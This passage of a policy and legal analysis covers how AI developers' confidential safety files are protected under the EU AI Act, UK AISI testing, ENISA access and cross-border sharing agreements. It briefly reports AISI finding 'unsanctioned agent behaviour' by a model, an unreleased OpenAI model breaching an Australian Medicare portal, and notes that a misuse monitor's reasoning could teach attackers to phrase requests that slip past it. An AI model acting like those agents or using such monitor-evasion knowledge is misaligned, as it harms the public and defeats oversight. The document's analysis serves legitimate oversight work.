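Company A's main protection is Article 9, which covers confidentiality claims. The Commission can require the company to mark each passage it considers confidential, give reasons, supply a redacted version and briefly describe what it removed. If A does not do this in time, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It may also reject a claim because the passage is not secret, or disclose a secret passage because of an overriding interest.

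In either case, the Commission must tell Company A of its plan and give it one week to object. If A objects, the Commission can still adopt a decision that gives its reasons and sets a disclosure date at least a week after it notifies the company. EU law normally allows two months to challenge a decision in court, but by then B could have read the passage, so A would have to ask the General Court within days to suspend the disclosure. A developer that has already prepared its reasons for keeping each sensitive passage confidential has a much better chance of meeting this deadline.

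A developer that voluntarily supplies documents for an open case also counts as having agreed that others may see them under Article 8. This makes it harder for the developer to argue later that it gave the documents to the Commission alone. It makes little difference to who can read them, because the ring covers the whole file anyway.

Even if everyone follows the rules, B's advisers will remember some of what they read. They are not allowed to tell B how Company A designs its tests, but they may find it hard to ignore that knowledge when advising B on improving its own tests. The regulation sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms. A lawyer who does so may still face professional discipline, but a freelance biologist may have no comparable professional body.

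### Documents from before a case

Article 9 expressly forbids disclosure only of documents that the Commission obtained "for the purposes of proceedings opened" against a developer. The AI Office obtained most of what it holds before that stage. Developers send their Model Reports around the time of a launch, and the AI Office may request information and examine models before it opens a case. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), and the first requests for information followed two weeks later. In December, when the Commission was reportedly planning its first formal proceedings, it already had the answers to those requests.

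These earlier documents are still secret. Article 78 covers all information that authorities obtain in carrying out their tasks, whether or not they have opened a case, and Article 339 binds the officials who read it. But the developer may not be told that others may get access to these documents, because Article 9 requires the Commission to inform companies of this only for documents obtained for an open case. Once a case opens, B's advisers can see everything in the file, including documents that the Commission received long before.

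The one-week period to object may also apply to older documents, because the paragraph that creates it mentions only information that a company claims is confidential. The Court of Justice also held in *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986) that before the Commission gives a company's business secrets to someone else, it must hear the company and give it the chance to go to court. The Commission will probably follow the same procedure for all documents in a file, since treating them differently would risk a lawsuit. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by marking confidential passages when it first submits a document and asking the AI Office to confirm in writing that it will give notice before any disclosure.

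### When a member of the public asks

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to documents, also covers documents the Commission receives from companies. Applicants do not have to explain why they want a document. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can extend this by another 15 in exceptional cases.

The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm public security, regardless of any public interest in disclosure. If only part of a document falls under an exception, the Commission must release the rest.

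For Company A's report, the public-security exception should protect the appendix and probably the details of how testers got past the safeguards. Protection for the test methods depends mainly on the commercial-interests exception. The overall result is harder to keep secret, because an applicant can argue that the public should know whether a widely used model helps people make viruses.

The Commission must consult Company A before deciding whether to release the documentation, unless the answer is obvious. A can object but cannot veto the release. A dispute between the drug company PTC Therapeutics and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, clarified how specific A's objection must be.

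PTC had submitted a clinical study report to get permission to sell the medicine Translarna. After the approval, EMA received a request for the report from a competitor, according to *The EMA Access to Documents Policy Put to Trial* (2018), a note on the first ruling in the case. EMA decided in November 2015 to release most of the report. It had blacked out some details of methods, materials and laboratory tests, as the law firm Van Bael & Bellis described in *Court of Justice of European Union Confirms General Court's Judgments* (2020). PTC argued that the entire report was confidential.

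PTC lost, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises the reasons. An EU body may presume that a whole category of documents is confidential, but it does not have to, and can examine each document individually. A company that objects must identify the passages concerned and explain how releasing them would specifically harm its interests. A general fear that others might misuse the data is not enough. The company must give this explanation before the EU body decides, because the courts judge the decision on the information available at that time.

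The court also rejected PTC's argument that the report would give competitors a "roadmap" to their own approval. *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents* (Bore, 2020) notes that this departed from the opinion of the court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan. If Company A similarly argued that its report would teach rivals how to pass the AI Office's scrutiny, it would probably fail unless it showed which passages would help them and how. A general claim that the report is commercially sensitive would not be enough. A better objection would explain that pages 40 to 52 describe a scoring method that took the company a year to develop, that no competitor uses it, and that a rival could copy it within weeks.

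The Commission has another argument for refusing access while it investigates a developer. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice allowed it to presume that releasing documents from a cartel investigation would harm the companies' commercial interests and the investigation. Files under the AI Act are similar, because they also contain secrets that companies had to hand over under threat of a fine. But under the PTC ruling, Company A cannot force the Commission to rely on such a presumption. Even a company that expects the Commission to defend the whole file should therefore prepare objections to the release of individual passages.

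If the Commission decides to release a passage, Company A can ask the General Court to suspend the release. PTC won such a suspension, and EMA had to wait while the case continued. Once a document is public, however, no confidentiality ring limits its use. The law firm Bristows observed that PTC's competitors could use the data in countries outside the EU where the medicine lacked the ten years of market protection it had in Europe. An AI company in another country could likewise copy Company A's test methods with little risk of being stopped by a European authority.

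*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, a paper from the think tank cep, criticised the court for recognising the risk of misuse without acting on it, and called for new legislation to better protect commercial interests. The criticism is partly fair, because a competitor can request a rival's files without giving a reason. But PTC had not told EMA which passages would cause harm, so the case does not show that a well-prepared company would also have lost.

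### Do trade secrets defeat oversight?

Other critics think the AI Act gives companies too much protection. Gauci, in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that it lets them obstruct regulators by calling information a trade secret. Authorities must show that they strictly need the data, while a company can often delay them simply by claiming confidentiality. He writes that the Act has no procedure for settling such disputes, so companies can redact or withhold documents while authorities seek access. He proposes giving companies 30 days to prove specific harm. If they fail to do so, authorities would automatically be able to see the material in a secure environment.

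Gauci finds support in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about what explanation a credit-scoring company owed a person it had assessed. The Court of Justice ruled that the company could not decide for itself that trade secrets justified withholding information. An authority or court had to weigh the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

The argument is weaker for the Commission's supervision of AI models. Gauci quotes Article 78 as saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", but the adopted article contains no such sentence. The article also does not allow a developer to withhold trade secrets from the Commission.

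The July 2026 regulation came after Gauci's article and also supplies some of the procedure he found missing. Under Article 9(5), the Commission may disregard a claim of confidentiality if the company does not justify it in time. A developer that marks every page of a 300-page report as secret without giving reasons risks losing protection for all of it, although the Commission can read the report either way.

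Because Article 9(5) uses the word "may", the Commission does not have to disclose the whole appendix if Company A missed the deadline. Automatic disclosure would harm the public because of the company's mistake. The Commission can instead keep the laboratory details secret and release the routine passages that A failed to justify keeping confidential.

Gauci's criticism still applies more strongly to national authorities that supervise high-risk products. The July regulation does not cover their investigations, and they may need Article 75(3) because a developer has refused to give them information. Excessive confidentiality claims can also slow down the Commission. Before it shows documents to a company accused of an infringement, it must weigh the need to disclose each document against the possible harm. If several developers each claim confidentiality for hundreds of passages, even weak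 claims could take up much of the time of the AI Office's small staff. The Commission can limit the delay by setting short deadlines and rejecting claims submitted without reasons, but someone must still read those with plausible reasons.

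## Voluntary disclosure to foreign government testers

AISI can only access developers' material with their consent, and Britain has no equivalent of Article 78 of the AI Act to govern how testers store, share and delete what they receive. AISI and the developer therefore have to agree on how the material will be protected as well as what AISI can access.

### AISI's position in government

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a unit of the British government rather than a separate legal body. It belonged to the technology department until July 2026, when the government announced that it would abolish the department. AI policy and engagement with AISI would move to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). AISI now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office. If a developer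 had agreed to share files with "the department", those files could therefore pass to different ministers. An agreement that names AISI as the only recipient would avoid this problem.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, also help Britain's national security agencies prepare for new threats. Those security agencies have good reason to read a transcript in which a model plans a cyberattack, but they could also use it for their own hacking. No published terms let a developer forbid the institute from sharing such transcripts with the agencies.

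English law protects information that one party gives another in confidence, even without a written contract, so a developer could sue over a leak. Criminal law covers fewer leaks. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to leaks by officials that are likely to lead to a crime, which may include leaking a working attack but would not normally include leaking a company's training costs.

A minister said in a March answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These are a poor guide to what AISI receives because they mostly cover other kinds of cooperation, such as an assistant that Anthropic is building for the government's website. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the technology department, in reply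 to a freedom-of-information request, admitted it had run no trials under the OpenAI memorandum in seven months. The detailed terms of AISI's safety tests are unpublished.

### The terms of a test

The best public evidence on such terms is a Future of Life Institute comparison of how companies let outsiders test their 2025 models, based partly on the companies' own survey answers. The comparison covers outside testers in general, and AISI may have negotiated different terms.

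| | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest access for any tester | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Not stated | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Over 5 weeks |
| Does the company store test inputs and outputs? | Not if the tester objects and it is technically feasible | No | No, but testers may agree to share them | No |
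| May testers publish? | After company review; freely if they test the released model | After company review | Not stated | After company review |
| Names of testers | Published | Published | Unpublished | Unpublished |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had disclosed no outside testing of the models in the comparison.

OpenAI puts testers under a non-disclosure agreement for the period before release. The agreement is unpublished, but such contracts usually define what is confidential, who may see it and for what purpose. They also tend to allow any disclosure that the law requires. This exception rarely matters when the tester is a private firm, but for a government body it covers any disclosure that freedom-of-information law requires.

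The developer normally keeps the model on its own computers and lets the testers use it over the internet. It may also give them versions and documents that customers never get. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers early versions as well as the final candidates, and gave some testers access to a "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. The AI Security Institute wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had also supplied "non-public tooling and safeguard details". According to the law firm Burges Salmon, what OpenAI supplied included the written reasoning of the system that watches for misuse. An attacker could learn from that reasoning how to phrase requests that the system would let through.

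Short access periods limit what a good test result can prove. AISI got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released the model. Breaking a safeguard within a week shows that it is weak, but failing to break it could mean either that the safeguard is strong or that the testers ran out of time. Google and xAI also capped how many requests testers could send, although the caps were higher than for ordinary customers.

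Testers don't want the developer to keep their questions, so the EU's Code of Practice forbids signatories to store or analyse outside testers' inputs and outputs without express permission. The developer wants to know how long AISI keeps the model's answers, since they may include instructions for an attack, but AISI has not published its retention periods for material from developers.

A developer with the right to review findings before publication can correct mistakes and remove secrets, but it can also soften embarrassing results. OpenAI lets testers check the facts in its summary of their work and has the final say on what appears in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that it publishes with a model. A tester that disagrees can repeat the tests on the released model and publish without permission. This does not help if the problem existed only in an early version or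 behind a safeguard that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

### What reaches the public

AISI published its first results in May 2024, after testing five leading models for dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards. It identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers could not use the results to avoid an unsafe one. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that readers could not tell which companies had made the models or whether AISI had received the latest versions.

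AISI has since become more open. It names the models in some of its reports, and developers describe its tests in their system cards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* explains that AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report combines results from many models, while the companies receive the detailed findings so that they can strengthen their safeguards. Combined results reveal less about any single company, but they also put less pressure on the company with the worst score.

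The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not need to ask the developer before testing a model whose weights are already public. In October 2026 it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, but that further training could undo it.

The government is less forthcoming about which models AISI receives. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister answered that the government gave no "running commentary" on access, for commercial and security reasons, according to Parallel Parliament. But the secrecy is partly a matter of convenience. When the press reported in September that Anthropic had withheld a model, the Cabinet Office volunteered that AISI had just tested one from OpenAI.

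### Freedom-of-information requests

Requests for AISI's documents come under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the Cabinet Office normally has 20 working days to answer them. How well the Act protects a document depends largely on who wrote it.

Section 41 protects information that an authority obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence the supplier could sue over. A developer's risk report or a description of its safeguards fits this exemption well. A non-disclosure agreement strengthens the case for withholding a document, but officials cannot make it exempt just by promising to keep it secret.

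AISI's own test results are harder to fit under section 41 because AISI produced them. The testing agreement is also harder to fit. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a case about an airport's deal with Ryanair, a tribunal held that an authority does not "obtain" a contract from the company it negotiated the terms with. For the test results and the agreement, AISI would probably have to rely on the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, and under either one it must weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.

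The Information Commissioner, who handles complaints about refusals to release information, has apparently not yet ruled on AISI's testing agreements. But a December 2025 decision suggests that the Commissioner would have some sympathy for developers who want confidentiality. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had withheld parts of its records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. In ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner accepted that releasing the withheld parts could harm commercial interests and the conduct of government.

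Requests about less sensitive matters have had more success. When someone asked in 2024 how AISI had chosen the guests for a conference in San Francisco and what the event would cost, DSIT released part of the information within a week (*Response*, 2024). A request for the length of a test or the names of the models would fall somewhere between the two cases. A developer should tell AISI in advance which of these facts it considers secret and why, because the Act does not let the developer veto disclosure.

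### What AISI received in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but restricted it to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws. AISI tested it before the launch and, at the start of June, was still the only known body outside the United States with access, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. AISI later reported "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by the successor, Mythos 5. AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release in September.

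But Anthropic did not give AISI the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its launch on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that similar American organisations had received it, and that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic gave no public explanation, so it is unclear whether the choice was its own or was related to the US government's request to test models before AISI did.

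The AI Security Institute was well equipped to test the model. It receives £66 million a year and had already examined earlier versions. It still lost access, so expertise and a good record are probably not enough to guarantee a tester access.

### The EU's talks with OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that the Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos without getting an offer. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, would not say whether it had formally asked for Mythos.

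The Commission had also not settled who would use OpenAI's model. Regnier named three candidates: the AI Office, its parent department in the Commission, and the cybersecurity agency ENISA. When a journalist asked how they would keep the access from falling into the wrong hands, he promised the necessary precautions but did not describe any. A developer would struggle to judge the risk of granting access without knowing who would receive it or how it would be protected.

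Commission officials visited Anthropic in San Francisco in late May, and the company then offered Mythos to ENISA. Diena.lt's *„Anthropic“ suteikė ES prieigą prie DI modelio „Mythos* reported that the two sides still had to agree on the terms, including how much access Anthropic would gain to European systems through the model. If ENISA used Mythos to search a government network for flaws, its questions and the model's answers could show Anthropic where the network was vulnerable. ENISA would need to keep that information from Anthropic, and a promise not to store data would help only if ENISA could trust or check it.

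The talks took another three months, during which the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos. On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not receive Mythos 5.1. Gouin-Peyrot (2026) reported in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* that ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, about a week after that model's launch.

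The access went to ENISA, an agency that advises on cybersecurity and cannot fine the developers. This may have made it easier for Anthropic to agree, but ENISA's findings will be of limited use to the AI Office unless the terms of access allow ENISA to share them. Neither those terms nor the technical safeguards have been published.

The EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act offers some protection by barring ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, from passing on information if the supplier has made a reasoned request for confidential treatment. However, the same law makes ENISA's documents subject to the EU public access rules that caused problems for PTC. The confidentiality duty in Article 78 of the AI Act might not apply, since it binds those involved in applying that Act, and a voluntary cybersecurity test arguably falls outside it. A developer should therefore send ENISA a reasoned request along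 with the first documents.

### The Australian inquiry

Australia had no testing arrangement when one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the breach in August. It told the government on 10 September in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister made the breach public later that month.

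Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, then flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee on 6 October. He publicly apologised and described the attack as "not super sophisticated". He said OpenAI had delayed disclosure because it wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that the staff involved treated it as a technical matter and wrote to technical contacts instead of ministers.

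The evidence behind these statements stayed with OpenAI. The company was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Each organisation could learn about its own case without seeing the others. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government websites. The committee could question both companies about their searches, but to check the answers it would have needed the records or an expert with access to them.

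A committee could hear such evidence in private. Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987 makes it an offence to publish evidence from a closed session without permission. But the committee, not the witness, decides whether to release the evidence later. The committee also cannot in practice force someone who stays abroad to appear, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined.

Public embarrassment seems to have changed OpenAI's behaviour. Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify victims immediately, even with partial information, and the company reported another breach to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours. He also told the committee that OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report, because it had been trying to devise a standard on its own.

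### What the developer's consent is worth

Voluntary testing can be fast because the developer also gains from it. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, according to Burges Salmon, and OpenAI changed its products and safeguards in response. The American testers at CAISI found two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, which is less time than it would have had to reply to a formal request for information.

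Developers are probably also more candid when disclosure is voluntary. A company that shows AISI a weak safeguard gets free help fixing it, whereas the same admission to the AI Office could become evidence for a fine. But developers are likely to be most open about problems they want to fix, and they have less reason to invite testers whose findings could delay a profitable launch. Critics had doubts about this early on, and in 2024 Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* observed that Britain's voluntary arrangement of the previous year had produced "varied results".

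Developers also choose recipients by their own criteria. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he wanted to offer Mythos to governments allied with the United States. That is a defensible way to limit the spread of a dangerous tool, but it excludes many countries whose computers the model could be used to attack. Even an ally can wait months for access, as the EU did. ENISA got access five weeks after the Commission's new legal powers took effect, so those powers may have helped, but Washington had also eased its restrictions by then.

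The timing of the tests may matter even more. Outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 only after OpenAI had made it widely available to its own staff. A test before the public launch would also have come too late to prevent the Medicare breach, because the model that caused it had not yet been released. To cover such cases, AISI would need access during training, when the developer has the most secrets to protect and the least commercial reason to let outsiders test the model.

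If a developer refuses, AISI can still apply pressure, mainly through publicity. The British government gives up much of that pressure by declining to say which models AISI has received, and the public learned about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper.

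## Agreements for sharing files between countries

An authority that cannot get a file from the developer may be able to get it from a counterpart abroad. When Anthropic left AISI out of the tests of Mythos 5.1, American testers had the model, and AISI could have learned much of what it wanted to know from their results. Whether one government may pass on such material depends on its own law and on what the other government has promised.

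### The EU's condition

Suppose the South Korean science ministry is checking how Company A, the American developer in the earlier example, tested its model for biological risks. The ministry can demand A's documents under Korean law. It also wants to know whether A told the European Commission the same thing, so it asks the Commission's AI Office for the report A filed there.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and the member states to exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU. They must first have an arrangement with the other country that guarantees "an adequate level of confidentiality". The exchange must also be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The paragraph does not require them to tell the company that supplied the information, so the company might never learn that a foreign regulator has received it.

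The Act does not define "adequate". EU law on personal data lists what the Commission must examine in the other country, and the Commission publishes its decision, but Article 78 contains no such list and no duty to publish. It is unclear whether any arrangement met the condition for AI by December 2026. One candidate is the administrative arrangement on AI safety that the Commission signed with Singapore in November 2024, which covers information exchange and joint testing, but it would meet the condition only if it guaranteed confidentiality. A developer that wants to know which countries may receive its files can ask the AI Office which arrangements it relies on.

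The words "regulatory authorities" may exclude some obvious partners. The Korean ministry enforces a law on AI, so it should qualify. AISI and CAISI test models but cannot order a developer to do anything, so Company A could argue that neither is a regulator. If that is right, the AI Office could not send them A's report without A's consent, no matter how good its arrangement with Britain or the United States was.

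Member states can also make their own arrangements. A German authority that had received A's test scores from the AI Office might be able to share them with a country that has an arrangement with Germany but none with the Commission.

The Commission has experience with such agreements in competition cases. Under a 2013 agreement with Switzerland, the two competition authorities can exchange evidence from their investigations without the companies' consent when both are investigating the same or related conduct. They may use the evidence only to enforce competition law against that conduct.

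### The clauses an agreement needs

An agreement to share a report should name the recipients. If it names only "the Korean government", the science ministry could pass the report to the intelligence service, or to officials whose job is to promote Korean AI companies. The agreement should also state what the report may be used for, because officials who received it to judge biological risks might otherwise use it in a tax case or to plan a national AI model.

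Originator control means the recipient may pass material on only with the consent of the party that supplied it. The agreement has to specify who counts as that party, since Company A wrote the report but the AI Office sent it. If only the AI Office's consent counts, the two authorities can agree to show the report to a third authority without asking Company A.

A security standard keeps recipients from storing the report on poorly protected computers. A promise of "appropriate" protection lets each recipient decide what that means. A useful standard would specify the encryption, limit who can open the file, and require a record of everyone who does. It could also forbid electronic copies of the appendix with the laboratory details.

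A ministry can promise to warn the AI Office before it complies with a demand for the files, and to claim every exemption the law allows, though it cannot promise to defy its own courts or parliament. The warning is useful only if the AI Office passes it on to Company A in time for the company to object.

A duty to return or destroy the file keeps old reports from accumulating in every country that once asked for one. The duty has to cover notes, summaries and backups, although the AI Office can hardly check whether the ministry has deleted them all. Written confirmation from a named official at least makes someone responsible for the deletion.

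The remedy for a breach is the hardest clause to write. Governments can often claim immunity in another country's courts, so Company A would struggle to sue the Korean ministry in California. The agreement could let A claim damages in Korea, or the AI Office could agree to compensate A and recover the money from the ministry. If the only remedy is to stop sharing files, the ministry has a reason to be careful, but A gets nothing for its loss.

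### How medicines and securities regulators do it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds drug safety results that other countries need and production methods that competitors would like to copy. Section 20.89 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), governs how the FDA shares this information with other governments. Financial regulators cooperate through the *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002, last revised in 2012) of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members supervise stock and derivatives markets. More than 100 members have signed it.

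| Clause | FDA rule | IOSCO memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Named recipients | Foreign officials who do similar work to the FDA's | Authorities that have signed |
| Stated purpose | Joint enforcement or regulatory work | The purpose in the request, and related enforcement |
| Originator control | Onward disclosure needs the company's permission, or the FDA's confirmation that the information is no longer confidential | Other uses need the consent of the authority that supplied the file |
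| Security standard | Not specified | "Best efforts" to protect confidentiality |
| Notice of legal demands | Not specified | Required before the recipient complies |
| Return or destruction | Not specified | Not specified |
| Remedy for breach | Not specified | Loss of membership, but nothing for the company |

Before the FDA could share files confidentially with foreign regulators, it had to make an exception to its own transparency rules. It normally treats a foreign official like any other member of the public, and a record it discloses to one member of the public must be available to all. Giving a file to a foreign regulator would therefore have opened it to everyone. The FDA changed the rule in the 1990s, explaining that it wanted to share such information without having to publish it. An AI authority in a country with a similar transparency law would need the same exemption.

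Before receiving confidential commercial information, the foreign agency must state in writing that it has the legal authority to protect the information, and must promise not to disclose it. The FDA must then establish one of three grounds for sharing. The first is the company's written consent. The second is that sharing the information, for instance about a product's safety or quality, would benefit public health. The third applies to a foreign scientist who works at the FDA on a joint review and reads the information there. A company therefore cannot prevent the FDA from sending safety results abroad by refusing consent.

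Manufacturing trade secrets have stronger protection. The FDA may send them only with the company's express written authorisation, although a visiting scientist may see them if the joint review requires it. According to an archived FDA page, the agency also needs consent before it gives confidential commercial information to an international organisation.

In 2012 Congress allowed the FDA to share some trade secrets from drug inspections without the owner's consent, but only with governments that the agency has certified as able to protect them. The EU and the FDA signed a commitment under this law in 2017, after years of exchanging less sensitive files.

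For Company A, the results of the virus tests resemble a medicine's safety data, and its training methods resemble a manufacturing process. Under a rule like the FDA's, the AI Office could send Korea the results against A's wishes but would need A's consent to send the training methods. This division makes sense for most of the file but works badly for the appendix, which is both safety evidence and a danger to the public. The public-health ground would give the AI Office a reason to send the appendix and no reason to withhold it. An AI agreement therefore needs a separate rule for material that could help someone cause mass harm, whoever owns it.

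The FDA requires more of its own contractors than of foreign governments. Under Section 20.90, a contractor must sign a security agreement that covers, where appropriate, storage, copying, subcontractors, and document retention and destruction. Section 20.89 does not require these terms from a foreign agency, perhaps because governments are reluctant to tell each other how to run their offices. The omission is more serious for AI files, because a stolen drug application mainly harms the company that wrote it, whereas a thief can use a stolen hacking transcript against other people the same day. The AI Office could use the contractor terms as a starting point for its agreements with foreign authorities.

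Securities regulators share files mostly to catch fraud. A regulator that wants help must describe the facts, its purpose, why the information would be useful and which laws someone may have broken. The other regulator then sends what it has on file and, if asked, obtains bank and trading records from companies. It can refuse if complying would violate its own law, or on grounds of public interest or essential national interest.

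The memorandum lets the recipient use a document for the purpose stated in its request and for anything within the same general framework, including civil enforcement and criminal prosecution. These proceedings may be public, so a regulator that received a file in confidence can end up reading from it in open court. That is acceptable for an old trading record, which has little value except as possible evidence of fraud, but it would be reckless for a description of how testers got past a safeguard that still protects a model in use. An AI agreement should require the recipient to ask for a closed hearing or to prove its case from a summary.

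The memorandum gives private parties no right to block a request or suppress information, and only the authority that supplied a document can consent to further uses of it. If the AI Office and the Korean ministry adopted the same terms, Company A would depend entirely on the AI Office to protect its interests.

IOSCO's clause on legal demands is a better model. If a court or another body makes a legally enforceable demand for a document, the receiving regulator must notify the authority that supplied it before complying, and must claim any available exemption or privilege. A parliamentary subpoena would probably count as such a demand. The regulator would have to decline an informal letter from a committee chair, because it isn't legally enforceable.

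The memorandum is not legally binding, but regulators have a reason to keep their word because membership is hard to get and can be lost. An applicant must answer a questionnaire about its legal powers and attach the laws that support its answers. A team of other members checks the application, and a committee of senior regulators decides. An applicant that lacks a required power can join once its country has changed the law. If a member later proves unable or unwilling to cooperate, the committee can expel it. Members that leave must still keep what they received confidential. IOSCO's *EMMoU Frequently Asked Questions* explains that signatories to its newer, enhanced memorandum must also have the "legal ability and willingness" to protect confidentiality.

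This entrance examination is probably the most useful thing for AI authorities to copy, because it replaces the vague word "adequate" with questions that an applicant has to answer. But IOSCO's reviewers check only whether the applicant has the necessary legal powers, and do not inspect its computers. A ministry could have an excellent secrecy law and still store A's report on a server that is easy to break into, so an AI version would also need a technical inspection.

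### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements can limit what a regulator may demand from a foreign company. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars governments from requiring access to a program's source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, selling or using the program. Regulators and courts may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure (International Trade Administration, 2023). A footnote adds that such disclosure does not weaken the code's status as a trade secret.

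Canada therefore could not require every American developer to file its source code before launching a model, but it could still demand the code of one developer's monitoring system after an incident. The consumer group Public Citizen considers the exception too limited, and warned in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that such trade rules could greatly damage the regulation of technology companies. The objection is strongest for routine supervision. The words "inspection" and "examination" could cover a planned audit of a single developer, but a general duty to file code is hard to describe as a specific inspection.

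Article 207 of the UK-EU Trade and Cooperation Agreement, in the chapter on digital trade, contains a broader ban. Neither side may require access to source code owned by the other side's companies, whether or not those companies want to sell anything in its market. Courts and competition authorities are exempt. Other regulators may demand code under laws on "public safety with regard to users online", again with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

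That wording does not fit every AI risk. If the AI Office wanted a British developer's code to find out why a model helped with a virus, the people in danger might not be users of anything online. The Commission would probably rely instead on the agreement's general and security exceptions, which Article 199 preserves. It would have to show that the demand met the conditions for those exceptions, which could delay an urgent investigation.

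The second Trump administration has negotiated ten Agreements on Reciprocal Trade, mostly with smaller economies. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), by CCIA, an association of technology companies, reproduces their texts side by side. The typical clause bars the partner country from requiring American companies to give access to "a particular technology, production process, source code, or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business there. The exception for regulators resembles the one in the USMCA. Argentina's agreement also includes it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Argentina Agreement on Reciprocal Trade and Investment (ARTI) signed* (2026).

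The ban in these agreements covers more information than the exception does. Model weights, training methods and test transcripts may all be proprietary knowledge, but the exception mentions only source code and algorithms expressed in it. If Malaysia required every developer to file a full risk report before offering a model to the public, an American company could object that the country was demanding proprietary knowledge as a condition for doing business, and Malaysia could not rely on the exception for source code. Malaysia would have a stronger case if it requested the report after an incident, because the company would already be operating there. But if Malaysia would exclude the company from the market for refusing, the company could still call the request a condition for doing business.

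Losing that argument could be expensive for a small country. CCIA notes that if talks with Bangladesh over a breach fail, the United States may reimpose its earlier tariffs on some or all Bangladeshi goods. A dispute over an AI company's files could therefore lead to tariffs on Bangladesh's clothing exports.

The agreements are not binding until both sides complete their domestic procedures. The agreement with Jordan, published by the White House as *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Hashemite Kingdom* (2026), takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm they have done so, and either can leave on six months' notice. The EU, Britain, India and South Korea have only agreed frameworks with the United States for later negotiations, so the clauses in the ten agreements do not limit the AI Office or the Korean ministry.

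Future agreements may mention AI directly. In its *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade*, the trade-compliance association ICPA lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible result of the current USMCA review, though not as a published proposal.

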